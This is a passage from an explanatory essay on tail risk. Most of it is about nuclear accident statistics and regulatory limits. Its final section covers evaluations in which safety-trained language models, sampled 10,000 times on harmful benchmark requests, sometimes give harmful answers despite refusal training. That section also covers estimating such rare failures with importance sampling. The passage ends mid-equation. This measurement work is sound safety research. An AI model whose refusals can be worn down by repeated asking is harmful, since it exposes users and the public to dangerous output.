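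| Large release, Fukushima as three | 5 | 15,247 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 9,400 |
| Large release, Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,247 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 25,000 |
| Core damage, France only | 2 | 1,874 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 260 to 1 in 7,700 |

Raju prefers to count Fukushima as three events, because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. That count is right for estimating the average number of damaged reactors. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not independent, and the interval for six events is more appropriate. His count of large releases is also debatable because it includes Three Mile Island, where the containment building held back most of the dangerous material. Without that accident, and with Fukushima counted as one event, the rate of large releases is 1 in 7,600 reactor-years.

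*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. The historical chance of at least one level 7 accident somewhere in the world in a random five-year period is 14%. The chance of at least one accident at level 4 or above is 67%, so the probability of a "nuclear accident" depends on which levels are counted.

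At the Reactor Safety Study's best estimate, the expected number of core melts in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.8, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000. At the study's upper bound of 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number is 4.6 and six would be unremarkable, so the record is consistent with the published range but not with the best estimate.

The test is not entirely fair, because the study analysed two American plants and the record includes Soviet and French designs that work quite differently. The United States had one core melt in a commercial reactor in roughly 4,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one was 18%, so the American record on its own neither refutes nor confirms the study.

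### A Bayesian test of the manufacturers' figures

Raju mainly criticizes the much lower figures given for newer designs. The French company Areva calculated a core damage frequency of 7 in 10 million per reactor-year for its EPR, and the American company Westinghouse calculated 5 in 10 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

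He starts by treating every possible accident rate λ as equally likely and updates on the record using Bayes' theorem. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability density of λ is

T(λT)ⁿ exp(−λT) / n!

The probability that the true rate is below some claimed rate λ₀ is the area under this curve from zero to λ₀. When λ₀T is small, that area is approximately

(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

If reactors had been as safe as the EPR is claimed to be, the expected number of accidents by 2012, λ₀T, would have been about 0.011. The probability that the claim is right is 5 × 10⁻²⁴ with eight accidents and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ with six.

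To account for possible improvements in reactors, Raju lets the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gains experience, by up to a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. This raises the probability for the EPR to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ with eight accidents and 1 × 10⁻¹¹ with six. He also tests the assumption that French reactors are twice as safe as the world average, which makes little difference.

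These calculations are persuasive evidence that existing reactors are less safe than manufacturers claim the new ones are, but much weaker evidence against the claims for the new designs. No EPR or AP1000 had yet operated, and the claimed rate for the EPR is about 740 times lower than the average in the record. A model that allows at most a 50-fold improvement all but rules out such a design before any data are considered. Raju acknowledges that the choice of limit affects the numbers and invites readers to try others.

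Ord and colleagues objected to tiny calculated risks because nobody can be that sure of the model, and the same objection applies to a probability of 10⁻²⁴. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a new cooling system removes the old causes of core damage, accidents in reactors without that system should barely change that estimate. The poor record of earlier calculations is a reason to lower the estimate, but not by twenty orders of magnitude. Raju himself warns against using his figures as precise bounds.

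Raju's argument about short records is harder to dispute. India's prime minister called the country's safety record impeccable in 2011, after 335 reactor-years. Raju uses a later total of 394. Even if the true accident rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, which is worse than the world average, India would have had about a two in three chance of reaching 394 reactor-years without an accident.

Raju also infers from the industry's behaviour that it doesn't believe its own risk estimates. Indian law capped compensation at about 25 billion rupees per accident. At the accident frequency claimed for Kudankulam, the expected cost of covering the full amount is 2,500 rupees (about $40) a year per reactor, yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even part of the liability. Suppliers could have had other reasons to refuse, which weakens the inference. They might have doubted that the cap would hold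 after a disaster, and a company that one accident could bankrupt has reason to refuse a risk even when the expected value of taking it is positive.

### What the accidents cost

Counting accidents gives the partial melting of one fuel channel at Saint-Laurent the same weight as the explosion at Chernobyl. To account for severity, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) estimates the dollar cost of 216 nuclear incidents and accidents between 1952 and 2014. The costs include destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost production and fines, plus a sum for each death. Chernobyl and Fukushima make up 84% of the total cost, and the ten costliest events make up about 94%.

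*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), the preprint of their longer study, uses a slightly different dataset of 174 events. For events after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, a Pareto distribution fits well with an exponent of about 0.55, which is low enough to make the mean infinite. The fit uses 59 events and the standard error is about 0.07, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain an exponent so far below 1.

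The cost of a nuclear accident has a maximum, but nobody knows what it is. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an expected cost of about $1.5 billion a year worldwide if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times higher, although their formula with an exponent of 0.55 gives nearer $4 billion for the second case. The expected cost therefore depends on whether accidents costlier than any so far are possible.

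The number of costly events per reactor fell substantially after Chernobyl and then levelled off. The median cost of an event fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They also think companies began to report more of the small accidents, which by itself would lower the median and make the tail look heavier.

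They go further and claim that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", events so extreme that they don't belong to the same distribution as the rest. The proposed explanation is that beyond some point an accident escalates out of control. The case for a heavy tail doesn't depend on this claim. In the radiation data, four of the 15 largest releases cluster far above the fitted line, and a statistical test gives a p-value of 0.04. One of the four, however, was the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym, a Soviet plutonium plant. In the cost data the p-values are around 0.1, which is suggestive at best. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest accidents are dragon kings, but notes that the shape of the data weakens its tests.

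*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), which Sornette co-wrote, had already compared the exceedance curve from the Reactor Safety Study with the costs of 99 real events up to 2009, before Fukushima. The calculated curve has a thin tail, while the recorded costs have a heavy one.

Specialists in PRA answer that the comparison ignores what the calculations leave out. Many assessments cover only normal operation, or only failures that begin inside the plant, while the record includes accidents of every kind. This may be a sound defense of the method, but it means that the published totals did not cover all of the risk.

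The cost data also have weaknesses. Wheatley and colleagues took some figures from press reports and searched only in English. They count events at mines, fuel factories and reprocessing plants but divide the total by the number of reactors. Most of the reactors are older designs, and the forecasts don't account for improvements since Fukushima. An accident also costs more when a government evacuates more people or cleans more soil, so the cost partly reflects the response.

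These problems affect the forecasts more than the conclusion that two accidents account for most of the cost. Fukushima makes up nearly 60% of all costs in the preprint. If its true cost were half the $166 billion that Wheatley and colleagues use, it and Chernobyl would still account for roughly three quarters of the total. The forecasts vary much more. The preprint gives a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, while the published article gives 60 to 150 years for the same chance. The yearly loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded is $54 billion under their mildest assumptions and $332 billion under harsher ones.

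### The flood at Fukushima

Fukushima shows how a calculation can miss much of the risk even when engineers know about the hazard. The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In 2002 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, which looked like a generous margin.

Geologists had found evidence of larger waves in sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland along the coast to the north. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a great earthquake off Fukushima could send water up to 15.7 metres above sea level at the site. The calculation assumed that such an earthquake could happen there, which some experts doubted, and the company asked for more research before building any defences. On 11 March 2011, the tsunami reached about 15 metres.

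The earthquake had cut off outside power, but the reactors had shut down and the emergency diesel generators had started as designed. The flood then disabled 12 of the 13 generators, along with seawater pumps, electrical switchgear and some of the batteries. Raju shows that if each generator independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, the chance of 12 of the 13 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. The true chance was far higher because the flood was a shared cause of failure.

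TEPCO had designed for a single wave height, a plausible upper bound. Such a bound doesn't include the probability of a higher wave or the damage it would do. A rough guess based on the tsunami of 869 is that a wave high enough to flood the site comes once in 1,000 years. If so, the chance of a core melt from flooding alone would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, because such a flood would almost certainly melt at least one core. That is 20 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melts from all causes.

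An evaluator who cared only about expected harm, and gave the tail no extra weight, would also have found this alarming. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of $166 billion in damage is an expected loss of $166 million a year, enough to pay for watertight doors, generators on higher ground and probably a sea wall. TEPCO needed to include the large wave in its scenarios and give it a probability, even a rough one, before calculating the expected loss.

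### Whether reliability figures can rule out an accident

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, doubt that engineers could ever know that a reactor is as reliable as regulators require. They argue that people trust engineers' claims largely because experience keeps confirming them, as when bridges stay up and cars start. Tests and models never reproduce real conditions perfectly, but for most machines, long use reveals what the tests missed.

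Reactors can't provide that check. Being 95% confident that a design has fewer than one accident in a million reactor-years requires about 3 million reactor-years without an accident. The 388 reactors in Wheatley and colleagues' forecasts would need more than 7,000 years to reach that total, even if all were identical. Aircraft provide the check much faster. As Raju recounts, Boeing estimated that the batteries of its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. The error was obvious, and airlines grounded the planes.

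According to Downer and Ramana, governments nevertheless treat the calculated figures as established facts. Regulators class an accident on the scale of Fukushima as "hypothetical" instead of "credible", so they leave it out of decisions about where to build and how large an area to plan to evacuate. Economists also leave it out when they compare energy sources. A low probability thus becomes a reason not to examine the consequences, even though a distribution of harm is meant to include unlikely outcomes.

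The accident record rules out a worldwide core damage rate of 1 in 100 reactor-years, which some critics in the 1970s thought possible. For a new design, engineers can't use it to distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million, and manufacturers' claims fall in that range. This limits what engineers can know about a new reactor's safety, but it doesn't show that the reactor is dangerous.

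Defenders of PRA can give up the totals and keep the method. Some researchers Raju quotes do this, calling the method a platform for technical discussion between regulators and industry. He replies that its inventors promised realistic estimates of risk. His complaint about that promise is fair, but the method has led owners to fix weaknesses such as the pair of valves at Surry. Station blackout, the largest contributor to risk that analysts found at Surry in 1990, also destroyed the reactors at Fukushima 21 years later. An owner who took that finding seriously could have protected the emergency power supply without knowing how often great tsunamis occur.

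### The deaths that precaution caused

Radiation from Fukushima killed nobody in the first weeks. A Stanford study estimated about 130 eventual cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. It assumed that even tiny doses do proportional harm, which is disputed. The evacuation was deadlier. Wheatley and colleagues attribute at least 573 deaths to it, and a later survey by the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun found about 1,600. Many of the dead were old or ill, so it is hard to say how many would have died anyway, but the strain of moving and the loss of regular care contributed.

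These deaths belong in the accident's distribution of harm, because without the accident nobody would have evacuated. But the harm also depends on the response. Moving fragile patients more slowly, or sheltering some of them in place, might have saved lives despite exposing the patients to more radiation.

Japan then shut down its other reactors, and power companies burned more imported fuel. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated how many people died because of higher electricity prices. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, by up to 38%. The economists compared regions to estimate how much people cut their electricity use in response, and whether deaths in very cold weather rose more where prices had risen more. They found at least 1,280 additional deaths between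 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of its population.

This is a statistical estimate, so no one can identify the individual victims. It is valid only if nothing else raised winter deaths in the regions where prices rose most. Scaling it by population would give about 4,600 deaths nationwide, but rural homes and incomes differ from those in large cities. The estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would make it too low. But some of the deaths could have been avoided even with the reactors closed, for instance if the government had helped poorer households pay for heating.

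About 50 reactors, closed for four years, would have run for at most 200 reactor-years. At the worldwide rate of one core damage accident per 2,500 reactor-years, the chance of an accident in that time was about 8%. If the accident killed as many people as Fukushima, about 1,700 including deaths from the evacuation and from cancer, then by this rough comparison the closure prevented about 140 expected deaths and caused at least 1,280.

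At the same accident rate, that result would reverse only if the average accident killed about 16,000 people. Winds carried much of Fukushima's radioactive material out to sea, and a release towards a large city could have been far worse, but 16,000 is a high average. Japan's coastal reactors may have been more dangerous than the world's average reactor, since their owners, like Fukushima's, might have underestimated tsunamis. At five times the average accident rate, the threshold falls to about 3,300 deaths per accident. The comparison omits the financial cost of an accident and the more than 150,000 people who had to leave their homes, both of which favour closure. It also treats closure as all or nothing, when Japan could have closed the plants most exposed to flooding first and reopened each one once its emergency power was safe from the sea.

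## How nuclear rules limit averages and distributions

After a nuclear accident, Japan had to work out how much nuclear risk it would accept. Some other governments had set numerical limits decades earlier, but not all on the same measure of risk. The American goals for reactors limit averages. The American standard for buried plutonium waste limits two points on an exceedance curve, while Dutch and British rules limit how often an accident may kill many people at once.

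### The American safety goals

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission and an internal inquiry both urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the seven years of drafts that followed. The policy statement of 1986 says that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of its neighbours. It also says that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two *quantitative health objectives* give these goals numbers:

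- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

At the usual American rates of about 1 accidental death a year per 2,000 people and 1 cancer death per 500, the limits are 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

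Calculating a neighbour's risk of death requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and medicine, so the staff mostly use simpler subsidiary goals. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release before neighbours can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000. If such a release gave the average person within a mile a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death, the second limit would hold that person's risk to 1 in 2 million.

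The 1986 statement also suggested a limit of 1 in a million for any "large release", but the staff never found a workable definition of that term. They gave up in 1993 after concluding that every candidate definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

### Why the goals use the mean

The NRC compares the mean of each calculated distribution with these goals. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that drafted the first version in 1980, reasoned that a mean reflects some of the uncertainty because it weights every possible frequency by its probability. The NRC (1999) therefore described the goals as treating uncertainty implicitly. A median would have left out most of the effect of a long upper tail. Means are also convenient because a plant's mean core damage frequency is the sum of the means for its accident sequences,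 which isn't true of medians or 95th percentiles.

The 1986 statement says that using the mean doesn't remove the need to understand the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose a plant's mean core damage frequency is 8 in 100,000 a year, with a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is 10 times its median. The plant meets the goal of 1 in 10,000, but there is about a 1 in 5 chance that its true frequency is higher.

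The advisory committee complained in 1986 that it could find no appropriate guidance on including uncertainty in decisions. The NRC has since published detailed guidance on analysing uncertainty, but the final step still requires judgement. In *Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making*, a set of training slides from the power companies' research institute, Ferrante (2026) calls the mean the most significant number for decisions. He advises treating thresholds as guidelines rather than strict cutoffs, and leaves the choice to the decision maker when an uncertainty interval straddles a threshold.

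### What the health objectives average away

The objectives average over time as well as over uncertainty. The NRC (1998) pointed out that the objectives use yearly average frequencies, although risk can be much higher for short periods, such as when operators have partly drained a reactor's cooling pipes for maintenance. If a plant is 20 times as dangerous as usual for two weeks a year, its yearly average rises by only 73%.

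The objectives also don't account for how many people live near a plant. If two plants expose each neighbour to the same risk, but one has 1,000 people within 10 miles and the other has 100,000, both do equally well against the cancer objective, even though expected deaths are 100 times higher at the second. The advisory committee observed in 1985 that the cancer objective limits individual risk, not societal risk.

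The NRC's safety goals also include no objective for contaminated land. The prompt-death objective would have captured almost none of the harm from Fukushima, which forced a mass evacuation but caused no early deaths from radiation. After Chernobyl, NRC staff raised the problem of land contamination, but in 2000 they recommended against a numerical goal because their models predicted contamination poorly. After Fukushima, the commissioners chose to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis and left the goals unchanged. The weakness is in the choice of harm to measure, so even a complete distribution of deaths would leave out contaminated land.

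### The attempt to make the goals binding

The safety goals were for judging whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, and they have never been conditions for a licence. In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required, but they thought the calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

The staff's draft of Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, would have written the health objectives into law. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* argues that the objectives can't work in a rule based on measured performance, because the health effects are too small to observe. Among 100,000 people, a plant at the cancer limit would indeed cause only 0.2 cancer deaths a year, compared with about 200 from other causes. But the same objection applies to any limit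 on rare accidents, including limits on core damage frequency, and regulators check those limits by calculation.

An edited version of the draft struck out the clause for a different reason: the commission had always meant the goals to apply to plants in general, not to particular ones. The final rule, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026 without the binding objectives. Applicants must instead show an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics", according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* supports the new framework overall but criticizes it for setting no clear standard of "safe enough". Applicants now have more freedom to choose a measure, which leaves the public with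 less of a fixed standard to hold them to.

The rules may change further. The NRC is revising all of its regulations under a 2025 executive order and has proposed new rules on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting.

### Two points on a curve

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a repository in New Mexico, about 650 metres down in a bed of salt, for plutonium-contaminated waste from the American weapons programme. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates it under a standard that limits the exceedance curve itself. The standard, 40 CFR 191, sets a permitted release over 10,000 years for each radioactive element, in proportion to the amount of waste. Analysts divide each predicted release by its limit and add up the fractions. A repository that leaks half the permitted plutonium and a quarter of the permitted americium has a total release of 0.75. The curve of these totals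 has to pass below two points:

- The chance of a release greater than 1 must be less than 1 in 10.
- The chance of a release greater than 10 must be less than 1 in 1,000.

Here are three invented repositories:

| Repository | Possible releases | Chance of more than 1 | Chance of more than 10 | Mean release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8% chance of 2, 0.5% chance of 20 | 8.5%: meets the limit | 0.5%: fails | 0.26 |
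| D | 13% chance of 2 | 13%: fails | zero: meets the limit | 0.26 |
| E | 9% chance of 9 | 9%: meets the limit | zero: meets the limit | 0.81 |

C and D have the same mean release, so a limit on the mean could not distinguish them. The standard rejects C for its tail and D because moderate leaks are too likely, but it accepts E, whose mean release is three times as large. The standard also puts no limit on releases beyond the second point. A repository with a 1 in 2,000 chance of releasing 1,000 times the permitted amount would pass, although its mean release would be 0.5. Two points limit the whole curve only roughly, and adding a limit on the mean would exclude some repositories with large mean releases that the two points allow.

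The EPA's criteria for applying the standard, 40 CFR 194, require the Department of Energy, which runs the repository, to account for uncertainty about the geology and the waste. The department has to draw random values for the uncertain quantities and calculate an exceedance curve for each draw, which produces a family of curves like the one Kaplan and Garrick described. It must calculate enough curves that, with 95% probability, the highest exceeds the 99th percentile of all possible curves at both points. The chance that N random curves all fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99^N, which drops below 5% at N = 299. The department calculated 300 curves.

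The application has to show every curve, but only the mean of the family has to pass, with 95% statistical confidence. The standard therefore limits the distribution over chance events, such as a future oil company drilling into the waste, but averages over uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. A small share of the curves can push the mean over the limit. Suppose 2% of the curves give a 10% chance of a release above 10, and the rest give none. The mean chance is 0.2%, twice the limit, so the repository fails even though 98% of its curves pass.

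The 95% confidence covers only the error from using a limited number of random draws. Running more draws would increase the confidence without providing any new information about the salt.

### The median or the mean at Yucca Mountain

The American government planned a separate repository for spent reactor fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to write a standard for it based on advice from the National Academies. The Academies' panel recommended in 1995 that the standard limit the risk to individuals, cover the time of highest risk even if that was hundreds of thousands of years away, and use the mean of the calculated results. The EPA's 2001 rule limited the dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem a year, but only for 10,000 years. (Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) A federal court struck down the time limit in 2004 because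 it contradicted the panel's advice.

In 2005, the EPA proposed keeping the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years, judged by the mean, and setting a limit of 350 millirem from then until a million years, judged by the median. The agency argued that over such long periods a few extreme simulations could dominate the mean, and that the median better represented the central tendency. Nevada and other critics objected to the higher limit and the switch to the median.

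The choice mattered because the uncertainty about doses so far in the future is very skewed. Nobody knows how fast the metal containers will corrode or how quickly water will carry the waste away, and these factors multiply. If the 95th percentile of the dose is 10 times the median, a repository with a median of 350 millirem has a mean of about 930. A repository with a median of 40 would be far below the proposed limit and have a mean of about 107.

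The EPA's final rule of 2008 lowered the limit for the later period to 100 millirem and applied the mean to both periods. On the assumption above, a median of 350 millirem would now imply a mean about nine times the limit, and even a median of 40 would imply a mean slightly above it. The stricter test would probably not have decided the licensing case, since the Department of Energy's licence application calculated a peak mean dose of about 2 millirem a year. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, before any licensing decision.

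There was a better way to address the EPA's worry about extreme simulations than using the median. If a simulation rests on assumptions that nobody believes, analysts should give it less weight and explain why. If the assumptions are plausible, the doses it predicts are part of the risk.

Analysts usually average the simulated doses in each future year and then take the highest average, which can hide large doses when their timing is uncertain. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, and in each the neighbours receive 300 millirem a year during a different tenth of the period. The average in any year is only 30 millirem, so the repository passes, although some generation is certain to receive 300. Greater uncertainty about the timing makes the repository look safer. For one person living at a given time, 30 millirem is still the right expected dose, but a regulator who also wants to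 know the worst dose anyone will receive has to look at the separate simulations.

### Limits that tighten faster than the death toll

Farmer's line raised the question of how much rarer a larger accident should have to be. The Dutch answer, used for chemical plants and adopted in the country's nuclear rules, is that the frequency should fall with the square of the number of deaths:

yearly frequency of N or more deaths ≤ 10⁻³/N², for N of at least 10

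The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Multiplying deaths by permitted frequency gives 1 expected death in 10,000 years, 100,000 years and a million years, respectively. Under this limit, an accident with ten times the deaths counts as 100 times as bad, because its permitted frequency is 100 times lower.

A plant can fail the Dutch limit even though it has fewer expected deaths than a plant that passes. Suppose one plant's curve follows the Dutch line exactly from 10 deaths upwards. Its expected deaths, given by the area under the curve, are 2 per 10,000 years. Another plant has a single possible accident, which kills 1,000 people and happens once in 100 million years. It causes 1 expected death per 100,000 years, a twentieth as many, but exceeds the limit tenfold. Squaring the number of deaths gives very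 large disasters a heavy weight, and whether that is justified depends on how much extra damage they do. The nuclear version of the limit also counts only direct deaths, so it leaves out later cancers.

British regulators limit risk to individuals and to society separately. A nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* set an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year and an objective of 1 in 10 million. This objective matches the Dutch limit for 100 deaths but is stricter because it includes deaths from cancer.

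The British target, though, stays constant above 100 deaths. A plant with a 1 in 20 million yearly chance of killing 10,000 people meets the objective, while one with a 1 in 5 million chance of killing 100 does not, even though the first has 25 times as many expected deaths. Operators must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even when a plant meets the target.

The American advisory committee used a much milder weighting in its 1980 draft. It raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power 1.2, to give companies a reason to reduce the potential for catastrophe. The commissioners left this out of the goals they adopted. A year later the reactor company General Atomics proposed a line for property damage with no extra weight. The table compares how the rules respond when an accident becomes ten times as large.

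| Rule or proposal | How much rarer the accident must be | How bad the rule treats it as being |
|---|---|---|
| General Atomics, property damage | 10 times | 10 times as bad |
| Advisory committee, early deaths | about 16 times | about 16 times as bad |
| Dutch line, direct deaths | 100 times | 100 times as bad |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, from 1 to 10 times the permitted release | 100 times | 100 times as bad |
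| British target, from 100 to 1,000 deaths | no rarer | equally bad |

The Dutch line and the waste standard give the tail more than proportional weight. The committee's exponent would have done the same, but less strongly. The British target singles out accidents above a certain size but treats them all alike, so a limit on part of a distribution isn't necessarily cautious about its far end.

### Defence in depth

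All these limits depend on calculations that may be wrong. American regulators already had a safeguard that needed no calculation, called *defence in depth*, which required several layers of protection so that if one failed, another could still prevent or limit a release. In 1956 the agency then in charge told Congress that safety depended on recognising possible accidents, making them very unlikely, and using containment and distance to protect the public if one happened anyway.

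Defence in depth still applies alongside numerical risk measures. Lecture notes by MIT professor Kadak (2008) summarise what the NRC looks for when an owner wants to change a plant's design or operation. The plant should keep a reasonable balance between preventing core damage, keeping the containment intact and limiting the consequences of a release. It should not rely too much on procedures to make up for a weak design, and its backup systems should be independent and varied enough for the uncertainties involved. Part 53 requires both defence in depth and risk metrics.

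Engineers disagree about what the extra layers of protection are for. In *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (1999), Sorensen, Apostolakis and two colleagues described a "structuralist" view and a "rationalist" one. Structuralists want the layers whatever the calculated risk, because the calculation may have missed something. Rationalists would calculate the risk first, then add layers to make up for the remaining uncertainties. To a rationalist, a fixed requirement for every layer can be redundant, because the calculation already accounts for the containment building and the backup pumps.

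One such requirement can penalise an improvement. For some new designs, the NRC accepted a goal that the containment should fail in no more than 1 in 10 core damage accidents. Suppose a plant would have 20 core damage accidents in 200,000 years, and the containment would fail in one of them, or 5%. The owner then prevents 16 of the 19 accidents in which the containment would have held. Core damage is now a fifth as common and releases are no more common, but the containment fails in one of the 4 remaining accidents, or 25%, so the plant misses the goal. The commissioners recognised this problem and told their staff to apply the goal in a way that wouldn't discourage accident prevention.

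Structuralists have a good argument when the calculation is incomplete. Suppose plant X has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and a containment that fails one time in ten, so it has a release once in 100,000 years. Plant Y has no containment but a core damage frequency of 1 in a million a year, so its calculated release frequency is ten times lower. Now suppose the analysts missed a cause of core damage that affects both plants equally. If that cause occurs more than once in 100,000 years, plant X is safer. Omissions of this size do happen, as when the Reactor Safety Study missed pump seal failures.

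This reply works only if the missing cause leaves the containment intact. Ferrante writes that analysts assume defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring will take care of the "unknown unknowns". At Fukushima, the flood that stopped core cooling also cut the power operators needed to cool and vent the containments, and all three damaged reactors released radioactive material. If an unforeseen cause defeats every layer in plant X, plant Y is safer, however often that cause occurs. An extra layer therefore protects against errors in the calculation only to the extent that it can fail independently of the other layers. A regulator can check part of that without probabilities, by looking at whether the layers share a power supply, a building or a height above the sea.

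## Experiments that measure rare harmful behaviour in language models

Language models are much easier to test for rare failures than nuclear reactors, whose cores nobody can melt thousands of times to find out how often the containment fails. An evaluator can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and the answers vary because the model picks each word partly at random. Researchers can therefore observe some rare failures directly and use them to estimate how often even rarer ones occur.

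### A clean test and a large deployment

A model that fails once in a million queries will fail regularly in wide use, but a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

| Number of queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

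At a failure rate of 1 in a million, a million queries produce one failure on average but have only a 63% chance of producing at least one, because some batches contain several failures and others none. The last row is realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. As with accident-free reactor-years, an evaluator would need about 3 million queries without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in a million.

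When each query is drawn independently from the same distribution and answered once, the true average failure rate determines both the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one. But a small test estimates that rate poorly if a few queries produce most of the failures. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 leads to a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the others never do. The average failure rate is 1 in a million, but a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of the queries that can fail. The distribution of failures across queries also matters when people repeat a query. Someone who sends one of the harmful queries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

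A failure rate gives only the frequency of harm. If 999 out of 1,000 failures cost $100 each and the other cost $10 million, that one failure would account for 99% of the total harm. Most experiments on rare behaviour count harmful outputs without measuring how bad each one is, so they provide the frequency data an exceedance curve needs but not the severity data.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

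Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five openly available models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They added none of the tricks that people use to get around safety training. For each request, they first generated a single answer by always choosing the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 answers at random. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

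| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232, roughly three in four. A request counts if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, and a request with a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 per answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model is dangerous on three in four requests in ordinary use.

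The judge's mistakes could account for some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. But even if every Olmo answer it flagged was a false alarm, the judge's error rate on that model was only about 1 in 50,000. The same rate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers would explain less than a quarter of its 74%. A judge may, however, make more mistakes with one model's style of answer than with another's.

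The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and another fails rarely on many requests. Which model is safer then depends on whether users ask once or keep trying, much as the choice between systems A and B depended on how far into the tail one looked.

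### Drawing answers from a less safe model

The *query-level risk* is the probability that a model gives a harmful output to one fixed query. It can be estimated by drawing 10,000 answers for every query, but this takes a lot of compute and can't measure risks far below 1 in 10,000. *Importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events, draws the answers from a different model that gives harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

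Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the comparison model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

risk = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

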